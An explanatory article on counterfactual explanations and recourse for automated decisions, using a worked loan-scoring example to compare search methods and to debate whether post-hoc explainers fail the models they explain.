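# Mismatch between model predictions and post-hoc counterfactual explanations, and the unreliable recourse that results

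## What is a counterfactual explanation, and when does it offer recourse?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ about a case for an automated system to decide it the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea to machine learning with the example of a bank that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have lent to the same person on £45,000. The attraction was that the statement is short and can be followed without understanding the bank's model. Even the small neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) in one of their tests had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would mean nothing to most applicants.

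Many people who ask for an explanation want something more practical, a change they can make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. The literature calls this recourse. The £45,000 sentence seems to offer both an explanation and recourse. Whether it does depends on details it omits, such as how the applicant might earn more and what else in the file would change in the process.

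Institutions give such explanations partly because of legal pressure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a machine takes alone, and to contest those decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues held that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court has since ruled that it does. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The judges found a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied, and held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy it. They said the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to inform the customer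 how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says this "could in particular be appropriate". A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual as a way to comply, but the ruling does not require anyone to provide one. The judges also did not require the variation to be small, feasible or useful in a second application, since they tied the right mainly to contesting the decision already made. Penalties for getting automated decisions wrong can be heavy. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports one such fine, which also covered insufficient information about profiling.

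### A loan model with two inputs

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score first and compare it with a threshold. Take a bank that scores applicants as follows, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0. The inputs that score exactly 0 form the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the model accepts from those it rejects. In this model the boundary is a straight line, income = 25 + 2.5 × debt. In a neural network or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), it can be jagged.

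An applicant with income 40 and debt 12 scores 1.6 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the bank refuses her. Any altered version of her data that would win approval is a counterfactual, so she has infinitely many. Three of them lie on the boundary itself:

| Change | New income | New debt | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 15 more | 55 | 12 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Owe 6 less | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Earn 5 more and owe 4 less | 45 | 8 | 0 | 0.65 |

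To put a raise and a repayment on a common scale, the last column divides the change in income by 20 and the change in debt by 10, then adds the results. The first route therefore costs 15/20 = 0.75 and the second 6/10 = 0.60. Per unit of cost, reducing debt raises the score by 1.0 and increasing income raises it by only 0.8, so no route to approval can cost less than 0.60.

### The Wachter objective

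Arithmetic is enough for two inputs and a straight boundary. For models in general, Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem. Write x for the person's data, x′ for the altered version, f for the model's score and y′ for the score the person needs. The counterfactual is the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

while the model itself stays fixed. The first term is a prediction loss. It is zero when the altered data get exactly the target score, and it grows with the square of the gap. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered data and the original. If the distance were missing, an applicant might get a counterfactual far from her own circumstances that happened to hit the target. If the loss were missing, the best answer would always be to change nothing.

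The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. For the loan applicant, with y′ = 0 and the costs above as the distance, the minimum at λ = 1 is a debt reduction of only 1, which leaves her score at −0.5. At λ = 10 the reduction is 5.5 and the score −0.05; at λ = 100 it is 5.95 and the score −0.005. The shortfall is 1/(2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the solution is close enough to the target. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches λ to the term that holds the distance or any other penalty, so a larger λ there pulls the counterfactual back towards the person.

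The choice of distance matters at least as much. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between people's values and the median, and adding the results. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies widely across the population. The loan example uses units of 20 and 10 for the same purpose. Adding absolute changes also tends to limit the change to a few features, which makes the advice easier to state. If the loan example had used squared changes in the same units, the nearest approved point would have combined a raise of about 5.9 with a repayment of about 3.7.

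Their test on law students shows how much the choice of distance can affect a counterfactual. The network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the researchers searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search gave race, which the data code as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, a student with a grade average of 3.7 got a counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6. With the deviation-weighted distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48.0 to 32.4. The model's prediction for the student was the same in both cases, so the impossible grade came from the distance measure.

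### What makes a counterfactual good

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired decision. Income 55 with debt 12 passes, but income 54 with debt 12 scores −0.04 and fails. A method's validity is the share of cases in which its output passes. Counterfactuals are valid by definition, but search procedures can return points that do not get the desired decision.

Cost is the size of the change. Researchers usually measure it as a distance (proximity) or as the number of features that change (sparsity), and the two measures can rank options differently. By sparsity, the raise and the repayment tie because each changes one feature, while the mixed route changes two. Excess cost is the cost of a valid counterfactual minus that of the lowest-cost permitted one for the same person and model. Advice to earn 15 more has an excess cost of 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. But if her lender does not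 allow early repayment, neither route that reduces the debt is permitted, so the raise becomes the lowest-cost option and its excess cost falls to zero.

These figures depend on the chosen units and don't measure the applicant's actual effort. With an income unit of 30 instead of 20, the raise would have a cost of 0.5, lower than that of the repayment. Any measurement of excess cost therefore depends on the choice of cost function. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) objects to a fixed, universal cost function on these grounds, arguing that effort is subjective and that the person affected knows it better than the method's designer.

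Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles real data from the desired class. Altmeyer and colleagues say that in lending, an applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who repaid their loans. An income of 300 with debts of 110 scores exactly 0 in the example bank, so it is valid, but the bank may never have lent to anyone with that profile. Faithfulness is how well a counterfactual reflects what the model has learned, rather than what the real data look like. If a model has learned something odd, its faithful counterfactuals will look odd too.

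A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the change it describes. Altmeyer and colleagues limit the range of a feature (age can't be negative) and how it can change (age can only increase). A method may as well treat age as fixed, because waiting many years for a loan is hardly feasible. They apply these limits to each feature separately, which they acknowledge is a simplification because features change together.

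### A point in the data and an act in the world

A counterfactual can fully succeed as an explanation without offering recourse. Wachter and colleagues print results for five law students, two of whom were black. The counterfactuals for those two raised their exam scores and changed their race to white. This is absurd as advice because the students can't change their race, but it may be the most valuable result as an explanation, because it shows that the model's score depends on race and gives the students grounds for complaint.

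The opposite problem is harder to spot. A counterfactual of this kind holds every other variable constant by definition, but real actions seldom do. Suppose the loan applicant finds a second job that pays the extra 15 but has to borrow 3 for a car to get there. She now has income 55 and debt 15, scores −0.3, and is refused again, although the counterfactual was valid and she did what it described. Changing another variable can also help. If she gets a raise of 5 and puts 4 of it towards her debt, she is approved with a third of the raise that the income-only route requires.

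Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated variables as independent, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public, and that one use of a counterfactual is to check a file for mistakes. Their defence is good for that use, because if the bank has recorded a debt of 12 where the true figure is 6, correcting the entry changes only that number. It is much weaker for someone planning the next two years of her life. Recourse researchers therefore distinguish contrastive explanations, which describe a nearby point that gets the other decision, from consequential recommendations, which describe actions and account for their knock-on effects. Beretta adds that actions need time to work, which changes both how demanding they are and who can take them.

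Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. She learns that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000, so she plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save the difference for two years. By the time she reapplies, she will be 34 and earning $55,000, but the counterfactual described a 32-year-old earning $50,000, and nobody has told her how the model treats someone with her new age and income. Her plan assumes monotonicity, meaning that saving or earning more than the advice required can do no harm. It also assumes stability, meaning that she would still be approved after small changes in the remaining features or, formally, that some box around the counterfactual contains only approved points. Günther and colleagues give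 an example of a random forest that violates both assumptions, in which working even more hours moves a person from approval back to refusal.

The example bank's model is monotone, meaning that more income or less debt never lowers the score. The counterfactuals that require the smallest change are still unstable, because minimising the change puts them on the decision boundary. The model refuses an applicant who reaches an income of 55 but has a debt of 12.1 instead of 12. An applicant who wants a safety margin has to make a larger change.

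Günther and colleagues propose that the provider state the limits of the advice alongside it. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice holds for any larger sum, provided that the applicant does not also open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. For the applicant to have recourse, the advice must also still work under the model the bank is using when they return, which a card about today's model cannot guarantee.

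### Timing, access and data

Counterfactual methods vary independently in when the explainer runs, how much of the model it can access, and whether it was given the training data. Discussions of these methods often conflate the three.

A post-hoc method explains a model after it has been trained. Joint training produces the model and the generator of its counterfactuals together. In CounterNet, a 2023 design, for example, a single network contains a predictor and a generator, and the predictor receives the generator's counterfactuals at every training step. The method of Altmeyer and colleagues falls between the two because it uses counterfactuals to shape the model during training but still relies on an ordinary search to find explanations for the finished model.

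Access to the model ranges from submitting inputs and seeing the decisions (queries), to seeing how the score responds to a slight change in each input (gradients), to seeing all the parameters. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for comparing 27 methods, sorts them into six families, which differ in the access they usually require.

| Family in Ahmed and colleagues | Typical access to the model | Typical use of data |
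|---|---|---|
| Constraint and logic solvers | Parameters or internal structure | Little or none |
| Gradient search | Gradients | Little, mainly for scaling distances |
| Representation learning | Varies | Many records, to learn what realistic cases look like |
| Surrogate models | Queries, to fit a simpler imitation near one person | Varies |
| Heuristic search | Queries only | Little or none |
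| Instance-based search | Decisions on known cases | The training records themselves |

Wachter and colleagues' method is gradient-based, despite the words "without Opening the Black Box" in their title. The optimiser uses the model's gradients, although the applicant never sees inside the model.

In the loan example, a post-hoc explainer inside the bank that has the three coefficients can calculate the easiest route to approval exactly, without knowing how the bank arrived at them. A consumer group that can only query the model could raise the applicant's income by 1 at a time and find approval on the fifteenth try, then lower her debt the same way and find it on the sixth. Neither would learn whether people with income 40 and debt 6 tend to repay, which bears on plausibility and requires data. Critics who call post-hoc methods misaligned with the models they explain are making a claim about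 timing, so a failure caused by missing gradients or records is not evidence for it.

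## Does ignorance of how a model was trained make its explanations wrong?

The claim about timing comes mainly from *CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021), which also proposes joint training as the remedy. The paper starts from the trade-off between cost and validity that Wachter and colleagues managed with the weight λ. Good advice lies just past the decision boundary, so the explainer has to locate that boundary. In the loan example, the bank refuses the applicant after a repayment of 5.9 but approves her after one of 6.1.

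### The argument for misalignment

In 2021, Guo and colleagues wrote that existing post-hoc techniques "do not have access to the ML model's decision boundary", and that their explanations therefore "align poorly" with the model. Both that paper and its published version, *CounterNet* (2023), call the search for a counterfactual "completely uninformed" by the model's training and the resulting boundary.

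The argument is more persuasive as a claim about what a counterfactual generator can learn during training and what that training rewards. Training takes a model through thousands of past cases, and the boundary shifts a little at each step. A generator trained alongside the model can learn from all those cases which changes tend to cross the boundary. A search that starts afresh for each refused applicant has not learned from them. Ordinary training also rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favours a boundary that applicants can cross easily. Guo and colleagues describe a "misalignment of objectives" between predictions and explanations.

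They add that post-hoc methods suit an outsider who has to explain someone else's proprietary model, perhaps without its weights or training data. A bank with a legal duty to explain its decisions can build the model and the explainer together, so it has little reason to accept those limits.

Later work makes the same argument more generally. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 case study of counterfactuals, argues that post-hoc methods operate independently of the model, which makes them portable but "prevents them from accurately capturing how these models make decisions". A 2024 survey, *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, considers image models that produce counterfactuals alongside their predictions more promising, and mentions CounterNet's higher validity.

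In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raised an earlier, different objection, that post-hoc counterfactuals might be unfaithful to the data behind the model. They did not doubt that a counterfactual gets the other decision, which their notation makes true by construction. They also took "post-hoc" to mean that the explainer has no knowledge of the model at all, so a term that sounds as if it refers to timing also covers the explainer's access to the model and its data.

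### The argument that counterfactuals are faithful by construction

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite view in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They argue that valid counterfactuals have "full local fidelity by construction" because the search works directly with the model. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) likewise states that the search runs on the classifier itself, "not some proxy for it".

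By contrast, explanations that rely on a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one, can be wrong. Even a surrogate that agrees with the model 99% of the time misleads in one case out of a hundred. Suppose a surrogate for the example bank gives debt a weight of 0.12 when the true weight is 0.10, but gives the applicant's present file the correct score of −0.6. The surrogate will predict that repaying 5 is enough. She repays 5, the real model scores her at −0.1, and the bank refuses her. Testing the altered file on the real model would have caught the error. CounterNet could have the same problem in one of its proposed uses. Guo and colleagues suggest that its predictor could learn to mimic a proprietary model, but a counterfactual that works on the copy might then fail on the original.

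The guarantee covers only valid counterfactuals. If a search stops early and returns a repayment of 5.9 that doesn't change the model's prediction, the advice fails even though the search ran on the real model.

Altmeyer and colleagues consider fidelity too weak a standard. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, took an image of a 9 that it classified correctly, and had three methods turn the image into a 7. The network labelled all three results as 7 with high probability, so all three had full fidelity. The result from Wachter and colleagues' method was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Another looked like an adversarial example, meaning an input altered to fool a model. The most convincing 7 came from a method that uses a separate model of what digits look like, so it was unclear how much of the image reflected the classifier. We therefore cannot use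 fidelity to judge which image best represents what the network has learned.

Choosing which true explanation to give can also mislead people. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan, mostly because of age. In one counterfactual, the applicant would have got the loan if 5 to 10 years younger. In another, $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have been enough. Both are true of the model. Only the second offers recourse, but it leaves out age, the main reason for the refusal.

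### What a fixed model settles

One way to test both positions is to hold the finished model fixed and check what else the best counterfactual depends on. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) defines the nearest counterfactual as the closest input for which the model makes a different decision. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) also requires the result to be plausible and the change to be actionable.

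Write f for the model, x for the person's data, c for the cost measure and A(x) for the set of altered files that the explainer permits. The lowest cost of approval is then

c\*(x) = the minimum of c(x, z) over all z in A(x) for which f(z) = approve

and the excess cost of a valid, permitted counterfactual x′ is

excess(x′) = c(x, x′) − c\*(x)

Excess cost is never negative, and it is zero when no permitted route has a lower cost. If A(x) contains no approved file, c\* does not exist and the person has no recourse. For the loan applicant, c\* is 0.60, and a fifth of the cost of the advised raise of 15 is excess.

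These formulas do not depend on how f was produced. Suppose one bank got the weights 0.04, −0.10 and −1.0 by fitting ten years of repayment records, while a credit manager at another bank wrote down the same three numbers from experience. The two banks approve the same people. With the same costs and permitted changes, the applicant's best option at either bank is to repay 6, and giving an explainer the history of the weights could not improve on that.

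An explainer needs training data to define A(x), the set of allowed counterfactuals, if it allows only files that resemble those of people who repaid. But a bank can provide those records as easily after training as during it.

Validity is easier to check. The explainer submits the altered file to the model and reads the decision. One query is enough if the model always gives the same file the same decision. A post-hoc method that returns invalid counterfactuals has either skipped this check or failed to find a file that passes it.

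Showing that a counterfactual is the cheapest takes more work, because it means ruling out every cheaper file. Karimi and colleagues do this for finished models. They translate the model and the distance measure into logical formulas, then ask a solver whether any approved file exists within a given cost. If the solver answers no, it has constructed a proof. Each answer halves the range in which the lowest cost can lie. For the loan applicant, starting from a range of 0 to 1, the answers would run as follows:

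| Is there an approved file at or below this cost? | Answer | Range left for the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Yes | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | No | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | No | 0.59375 to 0.625 |
| 0.609375 | Yes | 0.59375 to 0.609375 |

Karimi and colleagues' post-hoc method finds counterfactuals whose distance from the original input is within any chosen tolerance of the minimum. They compared it with three other methods on two datasets that stand in for loan approval (Adult and Credit) and one about pretrial bail (COMPAS), using 500 people with unfavourable predictions in each test. Where the other methods returned usable counterfactuals, theirs were closer by an average of 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS. Since their distances are close to the minimum, these figures approximate how much of the other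 methods' distance was unnecessary. All the methods explained models that had already finished training, so the timing of the explanations cannot account for the differences.

Most post-hoc searches also have information about the model's decision boundary. Most counterfactual generators use gradient descent on the model, as Altmeyer and colleagues point out in their 2023 work, so they have the current score and its gradients at each step. For the example bank, which has a straight boundary, that information is enough. A neural network's boundary can bend, so its gradients describe only the immediate surroundings and the search may end in the wrong place. Gradient searches have this problem no matter when they run. CounterNet's generator does get extra information from the predictor's internal representation of the applicant, but anyone who has the finished network can read that too.

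Guo and colleagues' own figures count against the broad version of their claim. C-CHVAE, one of the post-hoc methods in their 2023 comparison, reached 100% validity on all four datasets, though its counterfactuals required changes about 71% larger than CounterNet's. Explaining a model after training therefore does not rule out valid counterfactuals or, in principle, small changes, but particular methods may still require changes that are too large.

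### Four ways in which training can still matter

The reasoning from a fixed model relies on four assumptions: the explainer has enough time to find the best point, the decision boundary can be taken as given, the model's decisions are meaningful everywhere, and the bank will keep the model. Dropping each assumption in turn shows a different way that training can make recourse unreliable.

The model determines which counterfactual requires the least change, but finding it can be very hard. Mohammadi and colleagues note that verifying networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) adds results on how hard it is even to approximate the best counterfactual for ReLU networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour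 models. *CONFEX* (2025) explains that integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, will find the best counterfactual for a suitable model if one exists, while gradient methods may miss it. But exact solvers may not finish in a practical time, and *DASH* (2026) still describes a gap between them and faster methods whose output may be invalid.

Suppose the loan explainer can make only six queries. If it tries raising income first, in steps of 1, it reaches 46 without finding a change that gets the loan approved. If it has learned in training that reducing debt usually works better for refused applicants, it starts there and succeeds on the sixth query. It could learn this through joint training or by practicing on the finished model, as several post-hoc generators do. CounterNet is a fairly clean test of whether such learning helps, because its explanation losses never change the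 predictor's weights.

**The shape of the boundary.** Two models can be equally accurate and still differ in what they demand of the people they refuse. Suppose another round of training had given the bank this model:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.15 × debt − 0.4

The applicant again scores −0.6, but now repaying 4 is enough, and her lowest cost drops from 0.60 to 0.40. If few past applicants fall between the two boundaries, the bank may find no reason in its records to prefer either model. A post-hoc explainer can give advice with zero excess cost for both models, so excess cost does not show that one is harsher. A study that compares explainers on differently trained models may therefore be measuring differences between the models as well as between the explainers.

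In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues found that when some features could not change, their training method reduced the cost of counterfactuals by about 18% on average across nine datasets, though costs rose on two. They measured counterfactuals found by gradient search, which may not be the lowest-cost ones available.

A model has to make a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the "questionable improvisations" that classifiers make in regions without training data. They say these improvisations do little harm to prediction, since a classifier is supposed to generalise, but are a poor basis for explanations.

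Suppose the bank uses a random forest and has never had an applicant with an income between 42 and 44 and a debt between 11 and 13. Most of the trees vote to approve in that region only because of how they happened to divide the data. Earning 2 more, a change of size 0.10, would get the applicant the loan, but earning 5 more would get her refused. A perfect solver would recommend the raise of 2 because it is the smallest valid change, though a less exact search might miss it. Access to the training records would help an explainer avoid such regions. Laugel and colleagues conclude that using those records remains necessary for now.

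Mohammadi and colleagues say in a footnote that researchers commonly assume the model is fixed. But banks retrain their models, and Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) argue in *AVCG* that counterfactuals computed for a single model frequently become invalid when this happens. Suppose the applicant spends two years repaying 6, while retraining moves the constant in the bank's score from −1.0 to −1.1. She now scores −0.1, so the bank refuses her.

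Repaying 7 would have been enough, although that advice had an excess cost of 0.10 under the old model. Some excess cost can therefore be worth accepting as insurance against a change in the model. The history of the weights matters here because the bank that fitted its model to records will probably fit it again, and someone who knows the procedure may be able to estimate how far the boundary will move. The credit manager's three numbers may stay the same for years. Both banks use the same f today, so inspecting it would not reveal this difference.

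Only limited search puts the fault in the explainer. A costly boundary, an accidental pocket of approvals or a later refit can each harm an applicant whose explainer described the current model perfectly. The routes also call for different evidence:

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited search | On the same finished model, with equal access, data and computing time, a jointly trained explainer finds cheaper valid counterfactuals than a post-hoc one | A better post-hoc search closes the gap at reasonable expense |
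| Shape of the boundary | Training for recourse lowers c\* without a loss of accuracy | The savings vanish under exact search, or come only with worse predictions |
| Regions without data | Low-cost counterfactuals often fall in approved regions that hold no real cases | Such regions are rare in accurate models, or searches seldom end in them |
| Retraining | Counterfactuals that worked on the old model often fail on the new one | Most still work after an ordinary refit |

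## How does a search end at a counterfactual that fails or asks too much?

A limited search can give an applicant advice that won't get the bank's approval, or advice that works but takes more effort than necessary. One query to the deployed system that makes the real decisions will show whether the advice works, but not whether easier advice would also have worked.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from the applicant's file. It measures how the score responds to a slight change in each feature, moves the file a small step in the direction that most improves the objective, and repeats. Users must also choose the weight between prediction loss and distance. According to *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, they typically try a grid of values or fix the weight in advance.

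A badly chosen weight produces invalid advice even if the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose the weight multiplies the distance, so that a larger weight favours smaller changes. At a weight of 0.5, the best solution for the loan applicant is to repay 3.5, which leaves her score at −0.25. At weights of 1.2 or more, the best solution is to change nothing. The shortfall equals the weight divided by twice the rate at which the score rises per unit of cost. In a neural network that rate varies from place to place, so a weight that works for one applicant may fail for another. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), whose method alters images to change a classifier's decision, shows a sharp cut-off of this kind. The method succeeded with weights from 0.0625 to 1 and failed with weights of 2 and 4.

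One remedy is to aim past the boundary, for example at a score of 0.1, but the search can then run out of steps before it crosses. Suppose it changes only the debt, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the target. After five steps it has reached a repayment of 4.7 and a score of −0.13. Crossing the boundary takes nine steps, so a search limited to five returns advice that fails.

A higher learning rate makes each step of a search larger, so the search crosses the boundary sooner. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, varied the settings of Wachter and colleagues' method and found that higher learning rates tended to produce more advice that worked. They suspect that a large final step carries the file well past the boundary before the search stops. The applicant must then make a larger change. A search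 that follows the example bank's gradient changes income and debt together and crosses the boundary at a cost of 0.66, already above the minimum of 0.60. If the last step takes it to a score of 0.2, the cost is 0.88.

Curved or bent boundaries cause more trouble. Take a second bank whose model contains one ReLU unit:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.2 × max(0, 8 − debt) − 1.6

The third term is a bonus for debts below 8. The applicant, with income 40 and debt 12, again scores −0.6. At her current debt, the bonus is zero and has no gradient, so per unit of cost, raising income adds 0.8 to the score and repaying debt adds only 0.5. A search can therefore settle on a raise of 15, at a cost of 0.75. This is a local minimum, because any small adjustment either costs more or loses the approval. Repaying 5.6 of debt instead would earn her enough of the bonus to be approved at a cost of 0.56.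 A query would not reveal the excess cost of 0.19, because the bank would approve her with the raise.

A local minimum can also lie on the wrong side of the boundary. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) notes that neural networks may have several local minima, some of which do not produce the desired prediction. In a hypothetical model, repaying 3 might raise the applicant's score to −0.3, while repaying 5 lowers it again and repaying 7 leads to approval. A search that only accepts improvements would stop at 3. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that classify graphs. Its method adds random noise at the start to help the search avoid stopping at a local minimum, but some of the results still fail to change the label. Leofante and colleagues compared ten methods and found that only the gradient search by Wachter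 and colleagues returned files that the model itself rejected, which Leofante and colleagues attribute to local minima.

Gradient descent has no slope to follow in a flat region. If the second bank dropped the 0.05 × debt term and changed the constant to −2.2, the applicant would still score −0.6, but small repayments would not change her score. If she couldn't earn more, gradient descent would give her no useful advice, although repaying 7 would get her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) notes that gradient methods can fail with high probability even where a gradient exists.

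Decision trees are flat everywhere except at their thresholds, so gradient descent can't search them directly. One workaround replaces each sharp split with a smooth curve and runs gradient descent on the result. Suppose a tree gives a score of 1.0 if debt is at most 6 and −0.5 otherwise. At a debt of 6.2, a smoothed version might weight the two outcomes 40% and 60%, giving a score of 0.1 and an approval. The real tree gives −0.5, a rejection. The counterfactual works only on the smoothed tree, which one query to the real tree would reveal.

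### Random and evolutionary search

Methods that can't use gradients can try altered versions of the applicant's file and keep the ones that work. A random search draws files close to the applicant's and widens the range until the model accepts one. An evolutionary search starts with a batch of files, keeps the best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* calls evolutionary methods the most popular choice for categorical features, but they do not guarantee finding the smallest change that would work.

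The loan example shows why, even with only two features. Suppose a random search draws evenly from all files within a cost of 0.65 of the applicant's, in any direction. Only about 0.8% of these files would win approval, so 100 draws have a 44% chance of missing them all. If that happens, the search widens the range to a cost of 1, where a sixth of the files win approval but only about 2% of those cost 0.65 or less. The first approval it finds will almost certainly require more of her than necessary. More draws would help, but Ahmed and colleagues list high query counts as a weakness of this family of methods, and with dozens of features the low-cost approvals usually occupy a far smaller share of the space.

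Some heuristics use the model's structure to narrow the search. For a random forest, one approach finds changes that produce the desired prediction from a single tree, then checks whether they also produce it from the whole forest. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) warns that this may never find a valid counterfactual, because a change that gains one tree's vote can lose another's. Suppose one of three trees votes to approve incomes below 48, another votes to approve incomes above 50, and the third always votes to reject. An applicant with an income of 40 has one vote for approval. Raising her income to 51 gains the second tree's vote but loses the first's, so she still has one vote out of three.

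If the search keeps only files that the real model has accepted, its answers are valid for that model. If it runs out of queries before finding one, it may return nothing or its best failed attempt, though one more query would reveal the failure. A counterfactual that requires more change than necessary is harder to rule out, because an untried file might have been accepted with smaller changes.

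### Search with generative models and past records

Gradient descent and random search can both produce files unlike any real applicant's. Some methods avoid this by searching in the latent space of a generative model, a compressed set of coordinates from which a decoder reconstructs complete files. Altmeyer and colleagues write the general objective as

minimise, over z, loss(M(g(z)), y⁺) + λ × penalty(g(z))

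where M is the model, y⁺ the desired outcome and z a point in the space the method searches. The function g turns that point into a file. In an ordinary search over the features, g leaves its input unchanged. In a latent search g is the decoder, and its errors become part of the advice.

Suppose the decoder reconstructs the applicant's file as income 43 and debt 11 instead of 40 and 12. The search moves through the latent space until the decoded file has income 46 and debt 8.4, which scores exactly 0. If the provider reports the difference between the two decoded files, it will tell her to earn 3 more and repay 2.6. Those changes bring her real file to income 43 and debt 9.4, which scores −0.22, and the bank refuses her. If the provider reports the decoded target instead, the advice works at a cost of 0.66. A query reveals the error only if it tests her real file with the advice applied.

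Latent searches can also make large jumps. If most of the approved borrowers in the decoder's training data earned about 60 and owed about 5, a small step in the latent space may produce a file with those values. For the applicant, the cost is 1.7, nearly three times the minimum. Some of the excess may be unavoidable if the provider allows only realistic files. But the decoder may also have failed to learn about realistic borrowers closer to her. Ahmed and colleagues identify the quality of the learned representation as a bottleneck, along with the difficulty of decoding discrete features.

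Instance-based methods take their candidates from real records instead. The simplest method returns the nearest approved record. Suppose the bank has approved one person with income 41 and debt 5, and another with income 52 and debt 9. Matching the first profile has a cost of 0.75 and matching the second has a cost of 0.90, so the method recommends the first, with an excess cost of 0.15. A method can reduce the excess by moving in a straight line from the record toward the applicant and stopping just before the prediction changes to refusal. The line from the first profile meets the boundary at a cost of 0.61, and the line from the second meets it at 0.69.

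The results depend on who is in the data. An applicant with an unusual combination of fixed characteristics may have no approved record to copy, and where records are sparse, the nearest one can be far away. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared methods in *CEL*, a library of 14 counterfactual methods, and found that the case-based method SACE gave considerably more distant answers than the other methods for individual cases.

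Records can also produce invalid advice if the explainer selects people who repaid instead of people the present model would approve. Someone with income 42 and debt 9 may have repaid a loan in full, but the example bank's model rejects that profile with a score of −0.22. A single query to the model would reveal the rejection, but not that a bank with more records could have offered less demanding advice.

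### Surrogate models

A surrogate method samples files around the applicant, collects the real model's responses, fits a simpler model to them, often a straight line, and calculates the counterfactual from that simpler model. A straight-line surrogate fitted to the example bank's scores would recover the true weights, because the bank's model is also a straight line. If the surrogate is fitted to only a few dozen approvals and refusals, it may misjudge those weights.

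Suppose two surrogates both give the applicant's present file the correct score of −0.6 but get the weight on debt wrong. She can't increase her income, so they recommend only repayments:

| Surrogate's weight on debt | Advised repayment | Real score afterwards | Bank's decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | −0.2 | Refuse | 0.40 |
| 0.10 (the true weight) | 6 | 0 | Approve | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.4 | Approve | 1.00 |

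A weight that is too high leaves her repayment too small to get the loan, while one that is too low gets her the loan but has her repay 4 more than necessary. With a weight of 0.06, the surrogate makes a raise look more efficient than a repayment, so an applicant who could also earn more would be told to earn 15 more, at a cost of 0.75. That would also get her the loan, but still not at the lowest cost.

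A line fitted to samples from a wide area averages out bends in the model and may be wrong near the applicant. *CARLA* (2021), an earlier benchmark library, paired a recourse method for linear models with LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around one prediction. Its developers had to require sampling around the applicant's file to make sure the resulting weights were local. Even then, the recommended change may take the applicant outside the area where the line fits. In Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark, LARR, a method that relies on a linear surrogate, succeeded every time on a linear model of the COMPAS data and never on a neural network trained on the same data.

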